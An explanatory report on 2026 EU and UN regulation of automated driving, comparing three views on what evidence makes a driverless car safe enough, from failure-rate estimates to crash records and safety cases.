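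Since 2022, the EU has allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published in June, then lifted the cap for cars with that feature. The cap still applies to driverless taxis.

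The cap limits the harm from an unsafe design, but it also slows the collection of evidence. Suppose a company adds 1,500 taxis at the start of each year and each drives ten hours a day. The fleet would reach a total of 30 million driving hours late in the third year, and by then the software would have changed many times.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved worldwide rules in two parallel documents, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They apply to systems that let the driver stop watching the road and to cars with no driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers need audited safety management, credible test methods, and monitoring and reporting after release. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect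 within about a month. But in a notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of those countries do. As of early December 2026, it isn't yet in force.

The UN rules center on a safety case, and the draft set no single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, a higher standard than the average driver. However, a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they determine that level, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using quite different benchmarks. In San Francisco, the calculated injury-crash rate for human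 drivers varied about fivefold depending on the benchmark.

The working group is already discussing gaps in the rules. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end driving models because their decisions are hard to reproduce and investigate after an accident. A British paper raises the possibility of new requirements for cars that don't get the expected remote support, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. The US is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

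### Three views of what is enough

**Very low failure rates for learned systems can't be justified numerically.** Nobody can drive enough miles to demonstrate one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and every shortcut replaces the missing miles with an assumption. In the BMW example, 1,000 encounters stand in for 100,000, so 99% of the apparent evidence comes from the design and its assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a strong prior belief, and predictions from bug-fix curves assume that the curves continue far beyond the data. A figure such as 10^(−9) is then mostly a judgement, although it looks like a measurement. People who hold this view can still accept driverless cars and ask for lower speeds, a smaller ODD or a simple backup, whose benefits don't depend on knowing the failure rate so precisely.

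**A demonstrated improvement over human drivers is enough.** People already accept the risk of human driving, and a safer replacement prevents injuries even if nobody can explain every failure. A crash record also reflects the effects of hazards that nobody listed. At the rates in Waymo's record, human drivers would have had about 157 more injury crashes over the 50.7 million miles that its cars covered in spring 2026. Demanding proof against every rare disaster would have meant accepting those crashes to guard against something that might never happen. EU law partly supports this view, because it defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving.

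**The right standard is a well-reviewed argument with continued monitoring.** Regulators have to decide on a new car before it has a crash record, and on new software before anyone knows whether the old record still applies. Such an argument, called a safety case, lets them use all the evidence available. It also states its assumptions, so reviewers can challenge them and the company can check them in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the UN rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The danger is that a company finds a problem and fails to fix it, as happened with Waymo and the school buses.

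### The evidence on which they disagree

These views conflict more over new software and very rare disasters than over modest claims, such as an injury-crash rate for a large fleet. Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured well.

How well a good safety record predicts the safety of the next software release depends partly on how much the crash rate varies between releases. If the rate has barely changed over dozens of releases, a good record is strong evidence about the next release. If one release in 20 is much worse than the others, a good average over all of them offers little protection against another bad release, and each release needs its own safety argument. Waymo's pooled totals don't show which is the case.

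What can be guaranteed also depends on how much serious harm comes from new kinds of event. If most serious harm comes from familiar situations, a fleet's operator can measure and reduce the risk. But even an excellent record may not reflect the worst of the danger if the harm comes from a heavy tail, or from rare events that stop or endanger many cars together.

The case for numerical claims depends heavily on how often supposedly separate protections fail together. Good measurements of joint failures would make estimates like BMW's much more convincing, but the measurements would have to cover conditions outside the original test sample.

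The crucial evidence about a safety case is how well its assumptions hold in service. A company could compare each serious incident with the safety case it had beforehand. If the safety case included the hazard but the response failed, as seems possible with the San Antonio flood, better testing and monitoring might be enough. If reviewers had repeatedly approved arguments that left the hazard out, there would be much less reason to trust their next approval.
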